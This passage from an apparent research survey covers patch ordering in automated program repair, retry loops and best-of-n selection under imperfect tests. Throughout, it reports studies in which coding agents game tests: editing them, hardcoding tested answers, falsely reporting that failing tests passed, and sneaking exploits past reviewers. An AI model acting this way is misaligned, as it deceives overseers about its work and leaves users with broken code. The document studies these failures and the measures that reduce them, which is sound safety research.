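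Blocking still occurs in newer systems, though less often. T5APR sorts its candidates mainly by how likely the underlying model considers them. Gharibi and colleagues report 1,965 correctly fixed bugs if only the first plausible patch counts, and 2,309 if any plausible patch counts. The second total includes 20 bugs from two benchmarks that are missing from the first, and without them it is 2,289. An incorrect patch therefore blocked a correct one for 324 bugs, or 14% of those for which T5APR had a correct patch. For about three quarters of these 324, a person who read the first five plausible patches would have found a correct one.

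A further experiment changed only the order, keeping the same tests and patches. In *Prevarank*, Bhuiyan, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) sorted 23,032 plausible patches by eight repair tools for 168 Java bugs according to how often human developers had fixed similar bugs with the same kind of edit. The patches covered 346 pairs of a tool and a bug, each with at least one correct patch. A correct patch came first for 96 pairs in the tools' own order and for 122 in the new order. The number of pairs with a correct patch among the first three rose from 176 to 269. In the most extreme case, the new order moved the correct patch from 789th to sixth among the 810 plausible patches that one tool had produced for a bug.

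### Ordering patches from language models

Language models propose much better patches than SPR and Prophet did, and Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn against applying the older systems' ratios to them. Incorrect patches are now usually a minority of those that pass. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) examines 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed model-written tests and finds that 50 (21.8%) failed the developers' tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches by a GPT-4 coding agent, of which 12.75% passed the tests despite being wrong. Because few passing patches are wrong, even a random order would do fairly well on most bugs. A good order can still help on the hard ones, where bad patches make up a larger share.

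These systems seldom record blocking, so it is hard to tell how often it happens. Bhuiyan and colleagues note that most repair tools based on language models alternate between writing and testing, and rarely produce more than one plausible patch per bug. If such a tool stops at an incorrect patch, nobody learns whether a correct one would have come next. Bhuiyan and colleagues' own test on a language model used only one bug, for which GPT-4o mini wrote 20 patches, four of them correct. The new order put a correct patch in second place, but a random order would put at least one in the first two places 37% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the new order helps.

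When a model writes a list of candidate patches, the better ones tend to come first. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) records the position of the first correct patch for each bug. For LLaMA, one was 61st and all the others were in the first 15. For the other models, all but one or so were in the first 30. The study therefore capped candidates at 30 per bug, which kept most of the correct fixes.

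Some leading systems on SWE-bench collect several patches before choosing one. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes three ways they choose. TRAE groups patches with the same structure and starts from the most common version, SIMA picks the patch most similar to the others, and Zencoder has a language model choose among patches from four agents.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, compared rules of this kind on the same sets of patches. For SWE-bench Verified they used patches from six leaderboard entries, and for Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, ten patches per bug from an older repair system. Every rule in the table except random choice amounts to sorting the candidates and taking the top one, without running any tests. The numbers are counts of bugs for which the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests.

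| Rule for choosing a patch | SWE-bench Verified (500 bugs) | Defects4J (371 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 388.0 (expected) | 47.3 (expected) |
| Shortest | 382 | 62 |
| Most likely according to a small language model | 390 | 30 |
| Most similar to the other candidates | 403 | 73 |

Trying the shortest patches first was slightly worse than random order on one benchmark and better on the other, while the opposite was true of ordering by likelihood. Ordering by similarity to the other patches helped on both. Yang and colleagues' method, which also combines pieces of different patches, reached 426 and 87. At least one candidate passed for 443 of the SWE-bench bugs, so even the best rule missed some.

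These numbers count plausible patches, which may not be correct. A patch that exploits a gap in the benchmark's tests counts as a success, and ordering by similarity favours a mistake that several models make. The comparison therefore shows which orders find passing patches, but is only indirect evidence of which ones avoid exploits.

Tests can supplement similarity when choosing a patch. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026), an agent writes a patch together with a test meant to reproduce the bug. Choosing among the patches that came with such a test doubled the chance of picking a plausible fix.

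### Ordering by cost or by likelihood

Designers often choose an order to save time. Geiger and Barnett (1991), in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, give an algorithm that finds the order requiring the least effort on average for certain tree-shaped searches. The algorithm requires three estimates for each option: the expected effort of examining it, the chance that examining it yields a solution, and the chance that examining it rules out everything below it.

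A system that tests independent candidates until one passes minimizes its expected effort by starting with the candidate that has the highest chance of passing per unit of effort. If candidate 1 takes effort c₁ to test and passes with probability p₁, and candidate 2 takes effort c₂ and passes with probability p₂, testing candidate 1 first takes an expected effort of c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂. Testing candidate 2 first takes c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The first is lower if p₁/c₁ is greater than p₂/c₂.

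But a plan that is likely to pass the test isn't necessarily good. Suppose an honest plan takes ten minutes to test and passes half the time, while a shortcut that games the test takes one minute and passes 30% of the time. The shortcut has the higher ratio of pass probability to testing time, 0.3 per minute against 0.05. Trying it first cuts the average search time from 10.5 minutes to 8. The system returns a plan 65% of the time in either order, but trying the shortcut first doubles its share of the returned plans, from 23% to 46%.

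Prophet orders patches by how likely they are to be correct, and correct patches are what users want. Kang, Choi and Yoo (2022) use Bayes' theorem to describe this kind of ordering in *A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging*. The probability that a patch is correct, given evidence from running the program, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of seeing that evidence if the patch is correct. They applied this to an existing repair tool, using the values of variables during the tests as evidence. The new order cut the number of patches the tool had to test before it found a plausible one by a median of 68%. This makes the search faster, but does not by itself show that the first plausible patch is more often correct.

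To avoid exploits, the search order should also account for how easily each kind of plan passes when it is wrong. Suppose one patch has a 20% chance of being correct before testing, and incorrect patches of its kind pass 1% of the time. If it passes, it has a 96% chance of being correct. Another patch, which deletes a feature, has a 30% chance of being correct before testing, but incorrect deletions pass half the time, so if it passes, it has only a 46% chance of being correct. A system that sorts patches by their chance of being correct before testing and stops at the first pass would try the deletion first. It might never try the other patch, even though that patch is more likely to be correct if it passes.

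### Trying the least disruptive plans first

A commenter under *Defining a limited satisficer* suggested starting with the least disruptive solutions, and gave the example of keeping a room at the right brightness. The satisficer would consider adjusting the curtains very early and launching a satellite to block the sun much later. A mission to destroy the sun would come so late that the search would almost certainly never reach it.

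The commenter pointed out that following this order strictly means finding the plan with the least effort and side effects, n(x), among those that meet the threshold. Doing this exactly would remove the computational simplicity that makes satisficing attractive, so the commenter proposed an order in which n(x) generally, but not always, increases.

Unlike length or cost, n(x) is close to what people care about, and the order would work well if a system could measure n(x) accurately. But the search selects for low measured side effects, so a flaw in the measure can be as harmful as a flaw in the acceptance test. Suppose 99 plans pass the test and have accurately measured side effects between 10 and 50. Another plan passes and does serious damage, but it switches off the log that the system uses to calculate side effects, so its measured value is zero. The system returns this plan every time.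 The relaxed order would not reliably prevent this, since a plan with a measured value of zero would still tend to come early.

Program repair partly tests the idea, because a patch can have side effects on parts of a program that already worked. Xiong and colleagues measured these side effects as the distance between the sequences of statements that a test executes before and after a patch, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). On tests the program already passed, the average distance was 0.02 for correct patches and 0.25 for incorrect ones. They rejected a patch if the distance on any of these tests was too large, or was at least as large as the average distance on the failing tests. This removed 62 of the 110 incorrect patches and none of the 29 correct ones, far better than a size limit could do.

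The measure also rejects some correct patches and accepts some incorrect ones. When Xiong and colleagues applied it to 194 patches by human developers, it rejected 16, all of which had substantially changed how the program runs. An order based on the measure would put such repairs late in the list, behind any superficial patch that passes. It also accepted 48 of the incorrect patches from the repair systems, mostly because the changed code had too few tests to reveal what else the patch had altered.

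One patch for a Java library shows how a wrong plan can look harmless by this measure. The program crashed when certain elements of a list were missing, and the right fix is to skip those elements. A repair system called Nopol instead made the whole loop over the list depend on an unrelated setting named "repeat". In the existing tests, this setting happened to be true whenever the program had worked and false whenever it had crashed. The patch therefore passes every test and barely changes the program's behaviour on the previously passing tests, but it is wrong for other inputs. Xiong and colleagues generate additional test inputs to catch such patches. Without these inputs, a search that started with the smallest measured side effects would try Nopol's patch early and accept it.

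## Retrying after seeing the test's verdict

After a failed attempt, most coding agents read the error messages, revise the patch and rerun the tests until they pass. Each patch then depends on how the earlier ones failed, so the exploit share is no longer simply e/s. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes selecting among a fixed generator's outputs from repeatedly revising the generator's weights or prompt against a fixed test. An agent whose context fills up with failed attempts is closer to the second case, because its prompt keeps changing.

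A more detailed verdict tells the agent more about the test. If the verdict is only "fail", every search still running has seen only failures, so an agent without any randomness would work through a fixed list of plans, as in the previous section. If an error message gives the expected value, the next proposal depends on the test itself. The agent can use that value to find its mistake, or it can write code that produces the value only in the tested case.

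### How the exploit share rises

Suppose the exploit rate in the running example doubles after each failure, while the honest rate stays at 9.9%. The exploit rate then rises from 0.1% on the first attempt to 1.6% on the fifth and 51.2% on the tenth. Among plans that pass on attempt k, the exploit share is eₖ/(h + eₖ), where h is the honest rate and eₖ is the exploit rate on that attempt. The exploit share for the whole search is the average of these values, weighted by how often the search ends at each attempt.

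| Attempt cap | Returns a plan (fresh restarts) | Returns a plan (revising) | Exploit share (revising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 27.4% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 42.6% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 67.8% | 18.6% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 91.9% | 34.3% |

With fresh restarts, the exploit share is 1% whatever the cap on attempts. With ten attempts, the revising agent returns an honest plan 60% of the time, compared with 64% for fresh restarts, because it sometimes returns an exploit and stops before it would have reached an honest plan. It still looks much more successful, because it returns a plan of either kind 92% of the time, compared with 65% for fresh restarts.

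Occasional restarts limit how much retrying raises the exploit share. If the agent clears its history after every three failures, each block of three attempts has the same odds as the first, so the exploit share stays at 2.2% no matter how many blocks the search runs.

The example is one-sided because it assumes that the agent learns nothing useful from its failures. Suppose instead that the honest rate grows by half after each failure while the exploit rate doubles. Five attempts would produce an honest plan 80% of the time, about twice as often as fresh restarts do, with an exploit share of 2.1%. If both rates doubled, the share would stay at 1%. Whether feedback makes returned plans worse depends on which rate grows faster, so an experiment has to measure both.

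### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with coding tasks that can't be passed honestly. A language model altered the tests in SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench so that they contradict the written task. In "one-off" tasks a single expected value is wrong, and in "conflicting" tasks an added check contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed. Any pass is therefore a violation, whether the agent edited the tests or wrote code that treats the tested cases specially.

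GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short self-contained problems.

Zhong and colleagues also compared a single submission with repeated submissions, where the agent saw which tests had failed and could try up to ten times. Averaged over the models, repeated submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tests from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. If one task in twenty had contradictory tests, these averages would imply about 2.9 more passes on sound tasks and 0.25 more violations per 100 tasks. Allowing retries would then be worthwhile unless a violation does much more harm than a correct patch does good.

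But the increase in cheating is hard to interpret, because more attempts would raise the total even if the chance of cheating on each attempt never changed. Ten independent attempts with a 33% chance each would bring the total to 98%. The actual total is much lower, so most runs that don't cheat on the first submission don't cheat later either. The agents could also run the tests from a command line before submitting. Even the single-submission runs probably included some feedback, so the comparison may understate its effect.

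*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because altering the tests broke the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. Broken files could lower the cheating rates, since they can block every pass, or raise them, since an agent that edits the file to repair it may be counted as cheating.

### What repeated failure does to an agent

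In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined when research agents started cheating in runs where they cheated without being told to. In the 51 runs where they could identify a starting point, the cheating began a median of 71% of the way through the run.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects. The models usually began with an honest attempt, then looked for an existing copy of the answer when they got stuck. They could only read the code, so no failing test prompted the change. These searches were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on ImpossibleBench, where models cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. The two results are compatible because honest work stalls on a solvable task only if the task is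 hard, but always stalls on an impossible one. On an impossible task, an agent that understands the code quickly also has more time left to find a way around the tests.

The most direct evidence that failures push agents towards exploits comes from models' internal activity. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three open models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of story gave a direction they call "task badness". When the researchers told a model that its fix had failed for the Nth time, activity along this direction rose with N and levelled off at around ten failures. Changing the length of the test run, another number in the same message, had no comparable effect.

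They then followed the signal in Qwen3.6-27B as it worked on ImpossibleBench tasks. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the model's activity at that layer. It barely changed in runs where the model didn't cheat. Subtracting the signal from the model's activity cut cheating from 97% to 39% on one task, and adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87% on another. At these strengths, the model recognized the contradiction in the tests equally often, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer when the signal was reduced.

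A stronger dose eliminated cheating for a bad reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A signal that Anthropic labels "desperate" rose after each failed attempt at an impossible coding task, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Artificially increasing the signal led to more cheating. Anthropic notes that this doesn't show that the model feels anything.

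These experiments support the assumption that the exploit rate can rise with each failure, but they don't show how fast it rises. The artificial changes in Qwen were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so the signal probably explains only part of ordinary cheating. The pattern also varies between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in all failing runs and did not distinguish the runs that ended in cheating from the others.

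Once an agent has found an exploit, whether it cheats again depends more on remembering the exploit than on how many times it has failed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row and gave them a way to see the hidden answer. Models often played several games before they first cheated, but almost always cheated again afterwards.

Marking the exploit as rejected may not do much to stop an agent from repeating it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) showed agents their teammates' earlier submissions and changed only whether a cheat was labelled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and most copied it when it was labelled as rejected. These agents saw other agents' work rather than their own, but the result suggests that a failed exploit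 in an agent's own history can act as an example to follow, which a restart would remove.

### Longer loops

A test that gives a score lets the loop continue after an acceptable plan appears. In an early experiment, described in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a language model edit college application essays while another copy scored them out of ten and suggested improvements, for five rounds. Human annotators scored the same essays using the same criteria. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking because it happens within a conversation, without further training.

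When the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human annotators' scores. The gap between model and human scores was clear only when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. So seeing those rounds had changed the acceptance test as well as the proposals, and using a fresh judge for each revision would have avoided some of the inflation. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human scores for its essays were still rising at the end, but both models are now very old.

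Prompts can also be revised in response to the test's verdicts. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised the share of outputs passing a language-model judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the outputs identified defects no more precisely than before. An exploit in a prompt can do more damage than one in a single answer because the system reuses the prompt on later tasks.

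*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more search leads coding agents to game tests more. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents repeatedly revise a program using visible tests that check one feature at a time, and hidden tests then check whether the same features work together. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

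More revision steps did not close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew later in the search, and the worst tenth of programs often got worse too. Few of these false acceptances were deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had built each feature separately, and each passed its own test but didn't work with the others, which looks more like an honest mistake than an exploit.

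In one search, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it and returned a version that merely stored the visible tests' answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues also gave agents more informative tests, which checked some features together. These tests cut the gap from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Stronger models had smaller gaps overall, which suggests they can use the feedback better.

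More detailed feedback can also help an agent that is trying to deceive its reviewers. When Huang and colleagues told agents to get exploits past a review panel within five rounds, the agents succeeded in 40.5% of model-task pairs with detailed feedback and 20.3% with a bare rejection, although the detailed version also included a record of earlier attempts.

### Letting the agent stop without a pass

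If a loop ends only when the agent passes the tests or runs out of attempts, an agent that honestly reports an impossible task still has to try again. Zhong and colleagues let an agent that found an error in the task end the run immediately by requesting human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

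The exit reduced cheating more than instructions alone. GPT-5's 54% cheating rate was already with a strict prompt that told it to stop if the tests were flawed, and a looser prompt gave 66%. But on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt's wording was enough to cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating on SWE-bench, but agents also solved fewer tasks honestly. Making the tests read-only kept honest performance intact and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways.

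A later experiment by Gomez, which *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarizes, separated a way to report problems from a written policy against cheating. Across eight models, 23.6% of runs involved cheating with neither, 15.0% with the reporting option, 9.7% with the policy and 5.3% with both. With both in place, six of the eight models never cheated, and no agent that reported a problem also cheated. The two measures seem to work largely independently, since multiplying their separate effects would predict about 6%. (How many failures should make a system give up is the subject of "Deciding when to stop if a wrong acceptance is costly".)

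### How often current agents cheat

The best current models cheat much less than these experiments might suggest. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) gives results from the same test for some other models.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
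|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates do not isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because Gray Swan compares models on a fixed set of scenarios and does not test the same model with different attempt caps or kinds of feedback. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test also counts behaviour beyond passing a flawed check, such as crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a concentrated problem, since a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

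The low rates are recent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) finds that cheating on five agent benchmarks generally increased with successive model releases until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. But low rates on one test may not carry over to another. *CheatBench* (2026), which gives agents assignments they could finish dishonestly, concluded in September that frontier models were still highly prone to cheating.

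## Returning the highest-scoring of n candidates

Best-of-n draws n candidates independently from the base distribution, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, or nothing if that one fails the test. Unlike first-acceptable search, it distinguishes a plan that barely passes from one with a perfect score. Systems that rely on a reward model often have no threshold and always return the highest-scoring candidate.

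### How far best-of-n shifts the output

A plan's score quantile, u, is the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. A single draw is equally likely to land at any quantile between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below quantile u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1). The winner's average quantile is n/(n+1), which is useful for comparing best-of-n with quantilization (see "Quantilization: drawing at random from the top fraction"). With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the base distribution 47% of the time.

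Best-of-n makes no plan more than n times as likely as it was in the base distribution, even when scores tie. The system can return a plan only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the plan's base probability. If a model proposes a disastrous plan once in a million draws, best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000 runs on average, even if it gets the highest possible score.

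If no two plans tie, averaging the logarithm of the density over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

This KL divergence is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Ties make it smaller. Suppose the test in the running example gives only a pass or a fail, and the system breaks ties at random. Best-of-n then returns passing plans in their base proportions, just as first-acceptable search does, and the KL divergence never exceeds 2.3 nats, however large n is. A larger shift requires a score that makes finer distinctions.

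In the running example, those distinctions do harm because exploits outscore every honest plan. Best-of-n therefore returns an exploit whenever any of the n draws is an exploit, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

| Candidates | Honest plan, best-of-n | Exploit, best-of-n | Honest plan, first-acceptable | Exploit, first-acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
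| 10 | 64.1% | 1.0% | 64.5% | 0.7% |
| 45 | 94.7% | 4.4% | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The chance of returning an honest plan is highest with 45 candidates and falls as n increases further. First-acceptable search does better at every n above 1, and it needs only about 10 draws on average because it stops at the first plan that passes.

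The comparison reverses if exploits score just above the threshold and below every honest plan that passes. Best-of-n then returns an exploit only if no honest candidate passes. With 45 candidates, it returns an exploit in about 0.04% of runs, compared with 1% for first-acceptable search. Best-of-n can therefore be much safer or much more dangerous than stopping at the first pass, depending on which plans score highest.

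### The calibration curve

The calibration curve, Q(u), gives the average true value of the plans at score quantile u. Combining it with the density of the winner's quantile gives the average true value that best-of-n returns:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

In the running example, an honest plan counts as +1, an exploit as −1 and returning nothing as 0. The calibration curve is 0 up to the 0.9 quantile, +1 from there to the 0.999 quantile, and −1 above that. The integral is V(n) = 2 × 0.999^n − 0.9^n − 1. It rises from 0.098 with one candidate to 0.91 with 38, then declines, and with 600 or more candidates it is lower than with one.

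Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build on this identity, which was already known, to work out when best-of-n gets worse. One more candidate changes the result only if it beats the best of the first n. The new candidate jumps over quantile u if the earlier n all lie below u and the new one lies above it, which has probability u^n × (1 − u). This is largest at u = n/(n+1). The 101st candidate therefore mostly tests whether the calibration curve is rising or falling around the 99th percentile. If the curve never falls, V(n) never falls either. (If the curve has a single peak, V(n) has at most one too, a result that "Selection rules that discount the highest scores" takes up.)

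The curve V(n) depends on how the scores rank the plans, not on their size, so stretching or squeezing a reward model's scale doesn't change it. One large pool of plans with known true values is enough to estimate V(n) for every n up to the size of the pool.

Testing best-of-n up to some number of candidates can't settle how it performs with more. Suppose two reward models have the same calibration curve except in the top 0.01% of plans. With 32 candidates, the winner comes from that region 0.3% of the time, so the two models will look almost identical. With 10,000 candidates, it comes from there 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove in general that however well best-of-n does up to some number of candidates, a flaw further up the ranking could still make its performance decline with more.

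### What an extreme score reveals

Errors in the score may explain why a curve that rises through most of the ranking turns down at the top. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error. A very high score could then come from a good plan with a moderate error or from a bad plan with a larger one. The rarer the larger error is relative to the moderate one, the more strongly a high score indicates a good plan.

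Suppose half of all plans are good, with true value 1, and half are bad, with true value 0. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a plan with score s is good are p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the error. The table gives the chance that a plan is good for three common distributions of the error, each with a scale of 1.

| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
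|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

Gaussian errors become rarer so quickly as they get larger that only a good plan can plausibly explain an extreme score. Best-of-n keeps improving slowly as n increases, because the largest of n Gaussian errors grows only with the square root of ln n.

With Laplace errors, each additional unit of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor, e in this example. However high the score, a good plan is e times as likely as a bad one to have received it, so the calibration curve levels off at e/(1 + e), or 73%. Adding candidates eventually stops improving the chance that the returned plan is good, but doesn't reduce it.

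Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so extreme errors are much more common than under a Gaussian. An error of 100 is only slightly rarer than one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the plan is good. As n grows, the average quality of the chosen plan rises at first, then falls back to the base average. Gui and colleagues calculate that it peaks at 11 candidates in this example.

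If a small fraction of scores have heavy-tailed errors and the rest have Gaussian ones, the heavy-tailed errors account for nearly all of the highest scores as n grows. The quality of the returned candidate can then decline as it would if every error were heavy-tailed, and making the fraction smaller only delays this.

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with up to 512 candidates. In their main set, where true values were spread evenly over a fixed range, V(n) never declined with Gaussian errors but always declined with Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, which makes the distribution close to a Gaussian, V(n) was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually return to the base average. A stronger correlation between score and true value delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. For the heaviest tails,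 raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32.

The winning score doesn't help detect the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected highest score among n draws can grow like (ln n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means heavier tails. With 1,000 candidates, this expression is about 2.6 for Gaussian-like scores (θ = 2) and about 48 for θ = 0.5. The winning score can therefore grow fastest when it is least informative about the plan. The KL divergence doesn't help detect the problem either, because it depends only on n.

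### When bad plans have the larger errors

At worst, independent errors can make a very large search as unreliable as a single random draw. Real tests can make it less reliable than a random draw, because the size of the error often depends on the plan. For example, a reward model may score correct proofs consistently but give wrong ones scores ranging from very low to very high.

Gui and colleagues prove that if a score's errors are Gaussian and their spread varies with plan quality, the true quality of the highest-scoring plan converges, as n grows, to the level at which the spread is greatest. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than choosing at random. In their simulations with larger errors for worse plans, the selected plan's true quality declined within 512 candidates in four of six settings. In one of those four, the score still ranked plans fairly well overall,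 with a rank accuracy of 83%.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers are Gaussian with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and the scores of wrong answers are Gaussian with mean μw and standard deviation σw. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

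Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. For Gaussian scores, this means that the mean score of correct answers, μc, is greater than that of wrong answers, μw. With very many candidates, the highest-scoring one almost always comes from the group with the larger spread, whatever the means. Depending on these two conditions, accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, dip and recover, or rise and then collapse as n grows. The last pattern occurs when correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread.

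The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting this expression equal for the two groups and solving for n gives the point at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. n* rises steeply as the difference in standard deviations shrinks. With the same means, a difference of 0.25 in the standard deviations raises n* to about 3,000 candidates, and a difference of 0.1 raises it to about 5 × 10²¹, more than anyone could draw.

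The formula is only a rough guide to the best number of candidates, because it ignores how common correct answers are and uses an approximation that is poor for small n. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and that correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives seven candidates, but calculating the accuracy directly puts the peak at around five, where best-of-n is right about 65% of the time. Accuracy falls back to 50%, the same as for a single draw, at about 63 candidates.

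### Experiments with a stand-in for human judgement

Measuring the decline requires the true value of many outputs, which is expensive if people have to judge them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses ranked by the gold model. They then used best-of-n to select responses by a small model's score and took the gold model's score as the true value.

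The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described it well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over a single draw is

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

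After its peak, the gain in this formula declines very gradually as n increases. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak comes at about 150 candidates, or 4 nats, the gain disappears only at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million candidates. At 60,000 candidates, two-thirds of the greatest gain is still left. Rare exploits at the very top of the ranking can cause a much sharper fall, as in the running example.

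The smooth curve was an average over many prompts and measured agreement with another model, not with people. All the models were versions of GPT-3, so the values of α and β are weak evidence about current systems. Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score.

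The effect of training data remained unclear in 2022. More data gave better results, but Gao and colleagues found no pattern as clean as the one for model size. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the search may use.

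The argument assumes that the responses' true values follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. A search limited to a KL divergence of K can raise the average true value by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the true values. The data set a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this simplified model, provide no information about any others. The system can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M responses, which is about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, searching further brings no more improvement and only risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

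Because K is close to ln n − 1, the number of candidates worth drawing should increase with the amount of training data, but the theory does not establish how fast. Aouad and colleagues show that such gains are achievable using a method in which the number of candidates grows like the square root of M, while their upper limit would allow it to grow in proportion to M.

They tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and gave best-of-n up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score along each curve rose almost exactly in line with √(ln M). Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

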